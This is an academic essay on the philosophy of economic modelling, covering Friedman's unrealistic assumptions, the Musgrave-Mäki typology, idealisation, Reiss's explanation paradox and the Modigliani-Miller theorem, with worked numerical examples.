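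Mäki finds several incompatible positions in Friedman's essay and calls the result an "F-mix". He thinks one of them is realist, and he identifies it by separating two uses of "as if". In the first, we imagine a real cause acting alone, as when we say that a ball falls as if gravity were the only force acting on it. In the second, we imagine a cause that we know does not exist, as when we say that leaves grow as if they were seeking the sun. Friedman's general statements often follow the first pattern. He wrote, for instance, that a theory typically asserts that certain forces are important and others are not, which is a claim about causes. The leaves example follows the second, and Mäki says that his realist reading will ignore it. He also describes his project as partly a rewriting of the essay, so his reading is better evidence of what a realist can take from Friedman than of what Friedman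 held.

Hoyningen-Huene thinks that both camps have asked the wrong question. He counts 73 uses of the word "assumption" or its plural in the essay, about half of them in quotation marks, and infers that Friedman meant something other than a statement taken to be true. He proposes that Friedman had in mind the "ideal types" of the German sociologist Max Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately one-sided picture that nobody expects to find in the world, such as a market of perfectly rational traders. It exaggerates certain features of real cases so that we can see them clearly.

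The essay never mentions Weber, but Friedman probably knew his idea of ideal types. In the mid-1930s Friedman attended a seminar on Weber's work given by the Chicago economist Frank Knight, and in 1935 he helped edit a collection of Knight's essays. The essay uses the expression "ideal types" only in a late section on economic applications, so applying it to the earlier sections takes some inference.

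Hoyningen-Huene's most useful point, which does not depend on this history, is that Friedman's false assumptions are of two kinds. Some simplify a real factor and leave out others, as when a physicist ignores the air, and we can make these more realistic step by step. Others replace a real factor with an unreal one that has much the same effect, as when a billiard player is assumed to calculate shots that he actually judges by practised eye. Small corrections to the calculation would not turn it into an account of the player's judgement. Physicists have also made such replacements, for example by treating the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid, although it consists of separate particles. Doing so did not make them instrumentalists, but there is no obvious way to estimate the error that a fiction of this kind introduces.

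### Looking under the bonnet

Hausman's objection does not depend on which reading is right. In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, he grants for the sake of argument that economists want only accurate predictions about the phenomena that interest them, but denies that Friedman's conclusion follows. People who buy a used car want it to drive safely, comfortably and cheaply. By Friedman's reasoning, a test drive would be the only relevant test and buyers could ignore anything a mechanic found under the bonnet, but hardly anyone buys a car this way.

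The reasoning fails because a test drive shows only a small sample of what the car will do. If we could observe everything the car will ever do on the road, we would not need a mechanic. A theory's record is also only a sample, and we need theories most when we do not yet know whether they predict correctly. Hausman makes the same point elsewhere about a computer program that does calculations. We want only correct answers from it, but someone who studies how it works may discover that it will make particular kinds of mistakes.

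Hausman calls Friedman's goal for economics *narrow predictive success*, which means correct predictions about the phenomena a theory is meant to explain. *Wide predictive success* means correct predictions about everything observable that the theory has implications for. The theory of the firm has implications for prices and also for what managers will say about their decisions. The surveys of businessmen count against the theory on the wide standard but are irrelevant on the narrow one. Mäki notes that economists test assumptions, too, by drawing predictions from them and comparing these with data. So both sides test by predictions, but they disagree about which predictions count as evidence.

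In one of Friedman's examples, the person using a theory chooses the class of phenomena it is meant to explain. Sometimes all the sellers of a product quote delivered prices as if every shipment had started from the same place. An economist who wants to predict prices may assume that the firms are seeking monopoly profits and derive this practice from that assumption. A prosecutor may start from the practice and infer that the firms have conspired. The prosecutor's inference has to be tested against the firms' letters and memoranda, which the economist doesn't need to predict prices. Friedman accepted that a hypothesis could succeed for one of these purposes and fail for the other.

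This freedom is reasonable if the user names the class beforehand. If a theory's defenders can name it afterwards, they can dismiss any failed prediction as one the theory was never meant to make. A narrow class also gives the theory a narrow licence. An economist who has excluded what managers do from the evidence about a theory cannot then cite its success with prices as a reason to believe it about managers. (Fama's claim that the efficient market hypothesis is a good approximation for almost every purpose has the same form as Friedman's, but with a very wide class.)

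Friedman could answer Hausman that looking under the bonnet, at a theory's assumptions, can mislead. An inspector who found air at 15 pounds per square inch where the theory assumed a vacuum might reject the formula, even though it predicts the ball's fall well. Hausman allows for this by asking for a sensible mechanic, who expects worn parts and can judge which of them matter. A broken air-conditioner, for example, doesn't matter if the car will be driven in Alaska. He also concedes that inspection adds less when a theory has a longer and more varied record. But economic data are harder to interpret than a test drive, and he thinks this makes inspection more necessary.

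Friedman partly accepted this view. In the fourth part of the essay, he allowed that assumptions can provide indirect evidence about a theory, and that economists may have to rely on such evidence when they cannot yet make a decisive test. Picchio reports that this part was missing from the first draft, and that the historian J. Daniel Hammond attributes its addition to criticism from Friedman's colleagues Arthur Burns and George Stigler. Friedman still gave little weight to indirect evidence from phenomena remote from those the theory was meant to explain.

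Friedman thought the competitive model would correctly predict the effects of a cigarette tax, but not those of price controls in the Second World War. The cigarette companies' costs rose while the law held their prices down, so perfect competitors would have cut production. Instead, production increased substantially, which Friedman explained by each company's desire to protect its brand and market share. He added that people would doubtless have foreseen the model's failure. But they could have done so only by knowing something about the companies that the model left out, because its success with taxes did not indicate that it would fail under price controls.

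In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968, Friedman examined a theory's assumptions before its predictions had clearly failed. He criticized the use of the Phillips curve to keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation. He argued that workers care about what their wages will buy. Once they came to expect inflation, they would ask for higher wages to match it, and the gain in employment would disappear. Picchio points out that the curve still seemed to be predicting well, at least in the short run, so an economist who followed Friedman's 1953 essay would have had no reason to raise this objection.

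One can defend Friedman by saying that he was making a rival prediction, and that only later experience could decide between the two. But governments had to choose a policy before then, and the implausible assumption that workers would go on overlooking inflation was a good reason to distrust the curve. The surveys of businessmen are likewise a reason for caution when someone applies the same theory to price controls for the first time, though they do not refute its prediction about cigarette taxes, which has held up many times.

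## Which false assumptions are harmless, and how to tell

Some of a theory's assumptions are bound to be false, so economists have to know which false ones matter. In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, Musgrave (1981) sorted assumptions into three types, which he argued Friedman had failed to distinguish. A negligibility assumption is the claim that some factor has a negligible effect on whatever the economist is studying. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption is a temporary simplification that lets the economist develop the theory in stages.

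### One sentence, three claims

*Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) discusses Musgrave's example, the sentence "assume that the budget is balanced". A government's budget is balanced if the government spends exactly what it collects in taxes. An economist who writes Musgrave's sentence may mean that whether the budget is balanced makes no detectable difference to the result, that the result holds only for balanced budgets, or that she is treating the budget as balanced for now.

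Suppose she wants to know how much national income rises when the government spends an extra 10 billion dollars. In the simplest textbook model, people spend 80 cents of each extra dollar they have after tax. If the government borrows the money, the people who receive the 10 billion spend 8 billion of it, the next recipients spend 6.4 billion, and so on until income has risen by 50 billion. If the government raises taxes by 10 billion instead, taxpayers first cut their spending by 8 billion. The initial boost is only 2 billion, and income rises by 10 billion in all.

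The sentence is badly wrong here as a negligibility assumption, because the balance makes a difference of 40 billion dollars. The evidence against it would be two similar countries whose incomes rose by different amounts when one borrowed and the other taxed. The same assumption would probably be harmless in a study of how a cigarette tax affects the price of cigarettes.

As a domain assumption, the sentence limits the prediction of a 10 billion rise in incomes to governments that pay for new spending with taxes. Results from a government that borrows are therefore not evidence against the theory, but a 30 billion rise under a government that taxes would be.

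If the economist meant the sentence as a heuristic, neither government is a counterexample, because she works out the case of a balanced budget first and adds borrowing later. To refute her, critics would have to show that she cannot add borrowing, or that adding it does not make her predictions more accurate.

Musgrave argued that Friedman's dictum linking a theory's significance to unrealistic assumptions is false for all three types of assumption. It fails most clearly for domain assumptions, because less realistic ones leave fewer cases on which to test the theory.

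### Mäki's revisions and Hindriks's addition

A difference can be detectable and still not matter. A stopwatch would show that friction slows the sledge on the steep slope from 14 metres per second to 13.4, but the rider need not care. In *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, Mäki (2000) therefore distinguishes detectability from negligibility, which depends on someone's purpose. He adds joint negligibility assumptions, which concern the combined effect of several factors.

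Mäki revised the other two types as well. A theory of closed economies would apply to hardly any country if "closed" meant no foreign trade at all. In his 2020 article, Mäki lets such a theory apply also to economies whose foreign trade is negligible, and calls this an applicability assumption. He renames heuristic assumptions "early-step" assumptions, because the economist promises to relax them in later versions. He accepts Musgrave's case against Friedman for every type except this one, since an early-step assumption can be wildly false and still lead to something useful.

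This sorting works by paraphrasing the assumptions. An economist who falsely assumes that exports are zero can instead defend the claim that they are too small to matter for her purpose, which may be true. Mäki argues that this method has limits, because sometimes an economist's only reason for a false assumption is that she cannot solve her equations without it.

In *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, Hindriks (2006) uses the term "tractability assumption" for one made because the problem cannot be solved without it. He distinguishes the first-order assumption, such as that exports are zero, from the second-order assumption, which gives the reason for making it. He argues that the first-order assumption can often be false without harm, but the second-order assumption has to be true. When the reason is that a factor is negligible, the result is safe if the factor really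 is negligible. But when the reason is tractability, the solution may be far from the facts even if it is true that nobody can solve the problem otherwise. Hindriks therefore thinks a realist will want to get rid of tractability assumptions.

Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, follows economists who did so. In 1957 Robert Solow measured productivity growth as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not account for. If the amount of capital stays the same, the calculation is

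productivity growth = output growth − m × s × growth in labour

where s is the share of income that goes to wages and m is the mark-up, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. Nobody routinely records the cost of one more unit. Solow assumed perfect competition, under which price equals that cost, so m is 1.

Suppose the true mark-up is 1.25, wages are 60 per cent of income, and productivity grows by a steady 1 per cent a year. In a boom, firms use 4 per cent more labour and output grows by 1 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 4 = 4 per cent. Someone who assumes that the mark-up, m, is 1 will calculate productivity growth of 4 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 per cent. In a recession, firms use 4 per cent less labour, output falls by 2 per cent, and the same calculation gives 0.4 per cent. Productivity growth therefore seems to rise in booms and fall in recessions, even though it is constant.

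American productivity showed this pattern when economists measured it by Solow's method. In the 1980s Robert Hall attributed at least part of it to the assumption of perfect competition. He dropped that assumption to estimate the mark-up, but he had to assume that productivity growth was constant apart from random variation. In 1995 Werner Roeger removed the need for this second assumption by subtracting one measure of productivity growth from another, which cancelled out the unknown growth rate. Hindriks counts this as progress. He points out that nobody can compare the estimates directly with the true mark-up, which makes it more important that the assumptions are true. The same applies to share prices, because fundamental value is just as hard to observe.

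### Falsehoods to remove and falsehoods to keep

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted idealisations by the modeller's ultimate goal. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) summarises his three types. Galilean idealisation distorts things to make a calculation manageable, and scientists should remove the distortion once better mathematics or computers allow. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, assumes that the molecules never collide. At low pressure, including collisions would not change the predictions, so there is no need to add them. Multiple-models idealisation keeps several incompatible models because no single one serves every goal. The US National Weather Service, for example, forecasts with three models that make different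 false assumptions, because it has found that this gives the most accurate predictions.

*Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014) gives each type its own justification. A Galilean idealisation is much like a tractability assumption that someone intends to relax, while a minimalist one depends on a negligibility claim. Multiple-models idealisation has no counterpart in Musgrave's division, which deals with the assumptions of one theory at a time, but it resembles Thaler's practice of advising savers as if the market were efficient and explaining prices as if it were not. Mäki regards idealisations of this sort as differing in function, not in kind. That seems right for the efficient market hypothesis, where economists use the same assumption of costless trading for several purposes.

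Correct predictions alone do not show that an assumption is harmless. Caamaño Alegre quotes an example from the economist Tony Lawson, who concludes that polar bears are white from the absurd premises that they eat snow and that anything that eats snow is white. The conclusion is true, but the second premise wrongly implies that a black dog that eats snow is white.

A better check is to de-idealise the model, replacing its false assumptions with truer ones, and see whether its predictions change much. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes this test, but the truer model may not exist. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have set the standard for de-idealisation too high, and use examples from physics to identify at least three less demanding procedures. Researchers can also replace one false assumption with another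 and see whether the result survives. Fuller (2025) discusses this method, called robustness analysis, along with a similar division of assumptions. Robustness analysis cannot detect an error that all the versions share.

These checks are easiest if a model divides into accurate parts and harmlessly false ones, but *Models Don't Decompose That Way* disputes that models generally do. If several false assumptions produce a result together, someone who tests them one at a time may find each harmless and wrongly conclude that they are harmless together.

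### The three conditions for an efficient market

Fama's three sufficient conditions for market efficiency were that trading is free, information is free, and investors agree on what the information implies. Real markets do not meet these conditions, so it matters which conclusions still hold without them.

Suppose a share's fundamental value is 100 dollars but its price is 99.70, and buying and later selling it costs 0.5 per cent. A trader who notices the error and buys 1,000 shares will gain 300 dollars when the price corrects itself, but she will pay about 500 dollars in costs and so lose about 200 dollars. If trading were free, traders would buy until the price reached 100 dollars, and then nobody could profit either. The claim that nobody can profit holds with or without trading costs, so the false assumption that trading is free is harmless for that claim.

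The claim that the price is exact is false when trading has a cost. If trading were free, the price would be 100 dollars. With the cost, it can stay anywhere between about 99.50 and 100.50 dollars, even if traders know the correct figure.

Both results depend on who is trading. The member of the New York Stock Exchange in Fama's early tests, who paid about 0.1 per cent for a round trip, would make 200 dollars on the same 1,000 shares, and the buying would narrow the gap. An error of 0.3 per cent can therefore last only if nobody who has noticed it can trade for less than that. Even then, a saver who has already decided to buy shares can benefit by choosing the underpriced one, because she pays the trading cost whichever share she picks.

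Few people need prices to be exact. A company that sells ten million new shares worth $100 each for $99.70 loses $3 million on a sale of nearly $1 billion, which is unlikely to decide whether it builds a factory. Critics such as Thaler have much larger errors in mind. A trading cost of half a per cent cannot explain why a price would stay wrong by 50 per cent, so measuring trading costs will not settle their dispute with Fama.

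The assumption that information is free is harder to classify. Fama wrote that it may be enough for sufficient numbers of investors to have ready access to information. This is a negligibility claim, that the ignorance of the others does not affect the price. Corporate insiders are evidence against it, because prices did not reflect what only they knew. Fama could still defend the hypothesis by restricting it to public information, which makes the assumption a claim about domain. A price that took weeks to respond to a public announcement would then be evidence against the restricted hypothesis. The restriction is fair because we can usually tell whether information is public without looking at how the price behaved.

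Even public information takes work to analyse. If the research behind a trade costs another 0.2 per cent of the sum invested, pricing errors of up to 0.7 per cent can last. Someone who needs prices to be right to within 0.6 per cent could ignore either cost alone but not both together, which is why Mäki's joint negligibility assumptions are a useful addition.

Agreement among investors is the most troublesome of the three conditions, because the effect of disagreement depends on who can trade. If half the investors in the drug firm put its chance of approval at 0.5, the other half put it at 0.7, and both groups trade equally, the disagreement may be negligible, with the price settling near the 100 dollars that corresponds to a chance of 0.6. But if the pessimists own no shares and cannot easily borrow any to sell, the optimists will set the price at about 109 dollars.

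Fama's test was whether some investors consistently evaluate information better than the market does. It would miss a mistake that all investors share, such as misreading the drug firm's data in the same way. His condition, as worded, also allows this mistake, since investors who all make it still agree. Fama presumably meant that they agree on the correct implications. If so, the condition assumes that investors interpret information well, which behavioural economists dispute. He cannot treat that assumption as a harmless simplification without evidence about how investors interpret information.

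### Where the sorting is hard

A domain assumption can protect a theory from being false by restricting it to cases that never occur. Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, argues that idealising conditions help specify what a hypothesis is about, so they do not make it false. On this view, the statement that prices reflect all information wherever Fama's three conditions hold is not false merely because trading costs money. But no real market meets the conditions, so the statement is of no direct use to anyone buying a share. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks many economic models are overconstrained in this way. Caamaño Alegre reports one of her examples, a model of how workers lose their skills that has around sixteen assumptions. A result that depends on all of them may not hold anywhere outside the model.

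Mäki's applicability assumptions avoid this by including cases that nearly meet the condition. But judging that a case is near enough is again a negligibility claim.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of assumption an economist intended. Hall wrote that in his "own view" productivity shocks were not an important source of booms and recessions, so Hindriks classifies his assumption of constant productivity growth as a negligibility assumption. Hall also assumed a constant mark-up, but wrote only that his work "proceeds on the assumption" that its correlation with the business cycle was small. Hindriks takes this more distant wording as a sign that Hall made the assumption for tractability, but he is not certain. An economist who believes that productivity shocks cause recessions could assume constant productivity growth only for tractability, if at all.

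Economists may also change what they mean by an assumption. Musgrave conjectured that, under criticism, a negligibility assumption may become a domain assumption and then a merely heuristic one, and that nobody will notice unless they keep the types apart. Suppose an economist claims that trading costs have no important effect on share prices, and a critic finds small companies whose shares stay 4 per cent too cheap for months. The economist replies that she meant only heavily traded shares. When the critic finds mispricing among those too, she replies that she meant the hypothesis only as a first approximation.

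Such changes are sometimes good science. Newton at first ignored the planets' pull on one another as too small to matter. When astronomers' observations became more precise, he treated this simplification as a first step and eventually worked out the effects in his theory of perturbations. Defenders of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, made a worse change. Metals gain weight when they burn, so some defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, although they had no independent evidence for it.

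The economist's first reply is respectable if she defines heavily traded shares by something like trading volume and accepts that lasting pricing errors among them would count against her. But if she chooses the shares by whether the market has priced them correctly, her reply is empty. Her second reply commits her to producing a better approximation. Jensen's version of the efficient market hypothesis, which allows for costs, is a step towards one, but in 1991 Fama kept the costless version as his benchmark and left readers to judge where it was good enough.

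## How a false model can explain something true

An economist whose false assumptions prove harmless may be able to predict what will happen without knowing why. Economists usually want their models to supply the reason as well. In 2012 the philosopher Julian Reiss argued that this ambition is part of an inconsistent set of beliefs, which he called the explanation paradox:

1. The models that economists use are false.
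2. These models still explain things.
3. An account has to be true to explain anything.

If models are false and only true accounts can explain, models explain nothing. Anyone who thinks models do explain has to reject or reinterpret one of those two claims.

Reiss's main example was a model that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1929. In a simplified version, two ice-cream sellers share a straight street 1,000 metres long. They charge the same price, customers live evenly along the street, and everyone buys from the nearer seller. If the sellers stand at 250 and 750 metres, each serves half the street. If the first seller moves to 650 metres, the boundary between their customers shifts to 700 metres and he serves 70 per cent. His rival then has a reason to move too. They stop only when both stand in the middle, where neither can gain by moving. Hotelling used the model to explain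 why businesses crowd together in American cities and why brands of cider taste so alike. For cider, the street represents a scale from sweet to sour.

No real street is like this, yet many readers feel that they have learned why shops cluster. *How fictional accounts can explain* (Sugden, 2012) describes the paradox as a clash between what economists accept as an explanation and the view of most philosophers of science that an explanation should be a true description of causes.

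The three claims conflict only if the model itself is the explanation. Aydinonat, in *The puzzle of model-based explanation*, surveys the proposed solutions and suggests that the puzzle may not be real, because scientists usually interpret a model before using it to explain anything. A false model could then lead someone to a true explanation, much as a wooden car in a wind tunnel can lead an engineer to a true statement about a steel one. But we would still need to know what justifies the economist in drawing conclusions about the world from the model.

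### Isolating one cause

Some philosophers, including Rol (2013) in *Reply to Julian Reiss*, deny that economic models are false. Mäki, who has developed this view in detail, argues that a model's false assumptions can isolate one cause, as laboratory controls do. For example, a physicist who assumes that there is no air can work out how gravity alone would move a body and conclude that gravity pulls in the same way on bodies that fall through air. This conclusion can be true even though the body in the model is imaginary.

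On this account, we have to ask which parts of a model its user is putting forward as true. Mäki's *On a paradox of truth* discusses the Phillips machine, in which water flowing between plastic tanks represents money flowing through an economy. The quantity of water and the speed of its flow are supposed to correspond to something in the economy, but its wetness is not, so the fact that money is dry is no objection to the model. Nothing in the machine determines which of its properties matter, so its user has to specify them in what Mäki's *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* calls a commentary on the model.

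Reiss objected that Hotelling's assumptions do not isolate anything. Assuming that transport costs rise in proportion to distance, for example, does not remove transport costs. Mäki replied that it removes other things, such as the cost of loading and the effect of congestion. Similarly, placing ciders on a line removes every difference between them except sourness.

Mäki is right that these assumptions exclude something, but they also shape what remains, and the result may depend on that shape. If a third seller joins the two in the middle of the street, each serves a third of the customers. Any one of them can then move a few metres to one side and serve almost half, so the cluster breaks up. The model's clustering result therefore depends on the assumption that there are two sellers, so that assumption does more than exclude a disturbance.

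Reiss concluded that we cannot tell which part of such a model to believe. Mäki answers that he was defending only the possibility that a model contains truths, which is a separate question from whether anyone can recognise them. That is a fair reply to the claim that models must be false, but an economist who wants to explain something needs to recognise the true part. In *The explanation paradox redux*, Reiss (2013) complains that his realist critics have given no criterion for recognising it.

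Cartwright sets a stricter standard. She is interested in capacities, the stable powers of causes to contribute to an effect even when other causes interfere. Aspirin, for example, keeps its capacity to relieve headaches even in a noisy room where the patient's headache gets worse. As Sugden presents her view, a model can reveal a capacity if the modeller derives its result from the accepted principles of the subject. The accepted principle in Hotelling's model is that sellers seek profit, but this brings them together only when the economist adds a straight street, evenly spread customers and exactly two sellers. The result therefore shows how profit-seeking works in that setting, but doesn't reveal a capacity that it keeps in other settings.

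Cartwright worries that the results of overconstrained models, like the one with sixteen assumptions about workers' skills, depend largely on this extra structure. Sugden agrees that most economic models fail her test. She takes this as a sign that economic theory is unsatisfactory, whereas he thinks economists must be explaining things in some other way.

### Arguing from an invented world

Sugden accepts that economic models are false and that some of them explain, so he denies that only true accounts can explain. He regards a model as a description of an invented world, from which economists argue by similarity to the real one. Applied to Hotelling, one form of the argument is:

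1. In the model world, competition for customers causes sellers to cluster.
2. Sellers cluster in the real world.
3. There is therefore some reason to believe that competition for customers is at work in the real world.

This is an inference from similar effects to similar causes. Sugden thinks it is stronger if the result still holds when inessential features of the model change, and if the model world is "credible", meaning that it could be real given what we know about how the world works. A credible model can still be wrong about why something happens. Sugden adds that economists find it hard to build a simple model that reproduces a real pattern, so succeeding is a little surprising and gives the inference some weight.

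People will disagree about how similar a model's world is to the real one. Sugden imagines one economist who believes that most people choose rationally most of the time, and another who believes that they often rely on rules of thumb and make systematic mistakes. If a model of rational choosers reproduces a real pattern, the first economist will find the model more like the world and be more impressed by it. Sugden accepts this and is inclined to call explanatoriness "ultimately a psychological notion". In his view, a community of researchers earns its authority by discovering unexpected regularities that turn out to be predictable.

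This last standard is a good one, but a sense of similarity is not enough to meet it. Competition might make shops cluster, but so might shoppers' wish to compare goods, or a planning rule that allows shops in only one district. *Sugden on Economic Models* (2018), a conference abstract, argues that a model of this kind yields only a sketch of a possible explanation. To turn the sketch into an actual explanation, researchers have to exclude the alternatives, for instance by showing that planners in a given town imposed no such rule. They can then state that competition made these shops cluster, and that statement is simply true or false. Sugden's method may therefore show how a false model leads to a true explanation, but not that a false account can explain.

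*Explanation by Idealized Theories* (Niiniluoto, 2018) proposes that an explanatory theory has to be truthlike, or close to the truth as a whole, rather than strictly true, and that replacing its idealisations can bring it closer. The paper also points out that we can read an idealised law as a conditional statement about what would happen if its assumptions held. Such a statement can be true even if the assumptions never hold.

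### Debt, shares and taxes

The best-known theorem in corporate finance is a conditional of this kind. A firm can raise money by selling shares or by borrowing. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that, under certain conditions, the mix does not affect the total value of the firm's shares and debt. *The Modigliani-Miller Theorems* (Pagano 2005) lists three conditions: there are no taxes, bankruptcy has no costs, and financial markets are competitive and free of trading frictions, with all participants equally well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts market efficiency among the theorem's assumptions.

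Suppose two firms always earn the same amount as each other, an average of 10 million dollars a year for ever. One has no debt. Investors require a 10 per cent return on its shares, so the shares are worth 100 million. The other has borrowed 50 million at 5 per cent interest. It pays its lenders 2.5 million a year, which leaves an average of 7.5 million for its shareholders.

According to the theorem, the indebted firm is also worth 100 million, so its shares are worth the 50 million that its debt is not. Imagine instead that they traded at 60 million, which would make the whole firm worth 110. An investor who owns a tenth of those shares could then do the following:

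1. She sells her shares for 6 million.
2. She borrows 5 million at 5 per cent.
3. She buys a tenth of the debt-free firm for 10 million and keeps the remaining 1 million.

Before the trade, she received a tenth of what the indebted firm had left after paying 2.5 million in interest. Now she receives a tenth of the other firm's identical earnings and pays 0.25 million in interest herself. As long as earnings cover the interest, she receives the same income each year as she would have without the trade, and she has gained a million dollars. Other investors would copy her until their trades made the two firms equal in value.

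Borrowing looks cheaper than selling shares, since lenders accept 5 per cent, but it makes the shares riskier. If earnings drop to 6 million, the return falls from 10 per cent to 6 for shareholders in the debt-free firm and from 15 per cent to 7 for those in the indebted one. Shareholders want payment for that risk. They require 15 per cent on their half of the money while lenders accept 5 per cent on the other half, so the average cost stays at 10 per cent.

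Real firms and their advisers care a lot about how much to borrow, so the theorem looks like a failed prediction. Hindriks (2007), in *Concretization, Explanation, and Mechanisms*, thinks such a model can explain because its prediction fails. In what he calls explanation by concretisation, an economist starts with a model in which a regularity holds, observes that the regularity does not hold in reality, and replaces an assumption to see whether the change accounts for the difference.

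The obvious assumption to replace is that there are no taxes. In many countries firms can deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable profits. The table shows the effect of a 20 per cent tax if shareholders in the debt-free firm still require a 10 per cent return after tax.

| Millions of dollars | No tax, no debt | No tax, debt of 50 | Tax, no debt | Tax, debt of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
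| Average earnings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interest | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Tax | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Left for shareholders | 10 | 7.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Value of debt | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Value of shares | 100 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Value of firm | 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 |

The indebted firm pays half a million less in tax each year. This saving is as safe as the interest payments, so investors discount it at 5 per cent and value it at 10 million. Vernimmen's *Capital structure policies* summarises the result by saying that a firm with debt is worth what it would be worth without debt plus the tax savings, here 80 plus 10. The mix now matters, and comparing this case with the untaxed one shows that the whole difference comes from the tax. Miller wrote in 1988 that "showing what doesn't matter can also show, by implication, what does". Without the untaxed case, an economist might have credited the extra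 value to the low interest rate on debt, an explanation the theorem rules out.

The corrected model also makes a bad prediction, that firms should borrow as much as they can. Modigliani and Miller found that, under American tax law, firms seemed to have reason to carry much more debt than they did. Other economists then dropped the assumption that bankruptcy costs nothing. Suppose the prospect of bankruptcy lowers a firm's value by 3 million when it owes 50 million, and by 9 million when it owes 70 million. Borrowing the extra 20 million saves tax worth 4 million but adds 6 million in expected bankruptcy costs, so the firm is better off with the smaller debt. Pagano reports that economists still argue about whether bankruptcy costs are large enough to explain why firms don't borrow more.

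Correcting one assumption at a time can also leave a model without a definite answer. *Rethinking MM2* extends Modigliani and Miller's result on the cost of shares to cases where other factors in the model determine the tax savings. It finds that the model can fail to determine the value of the shares if it still omits frictions such as bankruptcy costs.

The table also doesn't show that any particular firm borrows because of tax. Managers usually know more about their firm than investors do, and tend to sell new shares when the market overvalues them. Investors therefore treat a share issue as bad news, which gives the firm a different reason to borrow. To separate the two explanations, economists would need firms whose tax rates differ for reasons unrelated to anything else about them. Pagano says that such differences are hard to find, and that this is one reason good empirical work in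 the field is so hard. Concretisation shows how much difference a tax would make if the rest of the model were right, but economists need evidence from outside the model to tell whether it is.

Hindriks adds that the method succeeds only if the basic model isolates a mechanism, so that it represents how the mechanism works when nothing interferes. Modigliani and Miller's model meets this condition fairly well. Its mechanism is that investors can offset a firm's borrowing by borrowing or lending on their own account, and this still operates, though less freely, when there are taxes.

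### Deriving the result again

Robustness analysis can also support a model. If economists keep the core assumptions, vary the others, and still derive the same result, they have some reason to believe the core assumptions. The history of the Modigliani–Miller theorem includes a good example.

Modigliani and Miller's original proof compared two firms with equally risky earnings. Pagano gives a modern proof that needs only one firm, so the result does not depend on every firm having such a counterpart. If there are no opportunities for arbitrage, the price of two streams of income together equals the sum of their separate prices. A firm's earnings go either to its lenders or to its shareholders, so its total value is the same however it divides them. Joseph Stiglitz reached the same conclusion in 1974 from a full model of market equilibrium.

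These proofs show that the twin was convenient but unnecessary. However, they all falsely assume that no tax favours debt, so they do not show that a real firm's borrowing leaves its value unchanged. Aydinonat also cites Chiara Lisciandra's objection to the method, which is that some idealisations are so tied to a model's mathematics that changing one produces a different model. It is then unclear what comparing the two models would test.

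Reiss went further and argued that robustness tests of economic models are impossible or, where possible, come out negative. The removal of the twin shows that this claim is too strong. Negative results are also useful. Hotelling's cluster breaks down with three sellers, so we should look for clustering where there are two competitors, and Sugden remarks that the model fits the Democratic and Republican parties.

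### Why putting the truth back is hard

Concretisation worked smoothly for taxes because the untaxed model is a special case of the taxed one. The economist changes the tax rate from zero to 20 per cent and recalculates. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) argue that philosophers have too readily assumed that all idealisations can be reversed like this.

One difficulty is that omitted causes may interact, so that putting one back changes how the others work. Another is that an assumption may be needed to keep the mathematics manageable. For example, economists study saving with a model of two generations, workers who save and retired people who spend. Adding children would make the model more realistic but also harder to solve.

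The difficulty can also lie in the concepts. In 1921 Frank Knight described an economic man with perfect knowledge of the present and perfect foresight. We can't make him realistic just by giving him some uncertainty about the future. Knight distinguished risk, to which we can attach probabilities, from genuine uncertainty, to which we cannot. He later called his economic man a slot machine, without intelligence, because someone who already knows everything has nothing to work out. A realistic version would have to reason, and we can't add that ability by adjusting a number.

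Finally, a model adapted to one place may not suit another. Knuuttila and Morgan mention field experiments on reducing poverty, which researchers often base on an idealised model of behaviour. A design that works in one region often does less well in the next, so the researchers have to remove the details specific to the first region and fit the model to the new one.

Corporate finance ran into these problems when economists dropped the assumption that everyone has the same information. The theorem has no parameter for unequal information that they could raise from zero, so they had to decide who knows what, what investors infer from a firm's actions, and which contracts the parties can write. According to Pagano, the resulting models are so numerous that even well-read scholars lose track of them, and a handbook devoted to them ran to about 1,000 pages in manuscript. When one of these models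 gives a different answer from the theorem, Hindriks's method cannot by itself show whether the difference comes from the corrected assumption or from something else the author added to make the model work.

De-idealisation may still be possible. Quack (2024) uses a case from economics in *How Narratives Can Deidealize Models* to argue that researchers can also de-idealise a model with a narrative about the situation they want to apply it to. But a promise to relax an assumption later is worth little until someone shows how to do it.

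### Whether models explain at all

The remaining way out of the paradox is to deny that economic models explain. Northcott and Alexandrova (2013) do this in *It's just a feeling*. They argue that we should distrust the intuition that models explain, and they consider why people have it.

In Anna Alexandrova's own account, models have a more modest role. According to Aydinonat, she treats a model as an open formula, a template for a causal claim with blanks to fill in. Modigliani and Miller's work might supply the template "in firms of a certain kind, a higher tax on profits leads to more borrowing". Researchers then have to find out which kind of firm this is true of, and whether it holds in the case they are studying. If it does, the completed claim explains the borrowing, and the model has only helped researchers know what to look for.

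Reiss replies that Northcott and Alexandrova beg the question by assuming that explanations must cite causes. He may be right about the logic, but people who want to act on an explanation usually need to know the causes. For example, a government that hopes to reduce corporate debt by changing the tax on interest has to know whether tax causes the borrowing.

Grüne-Yanoff (2013) holds in *Genuineness resolved* that some economic models may be true and that many are meant only to show how something could come about. Hotelling's model shows how shops could end up side by side without anyone planning it. Someone who thought only a planner could bring this about would learn something from the model, but would still not know why the shops in her own town are where they are.

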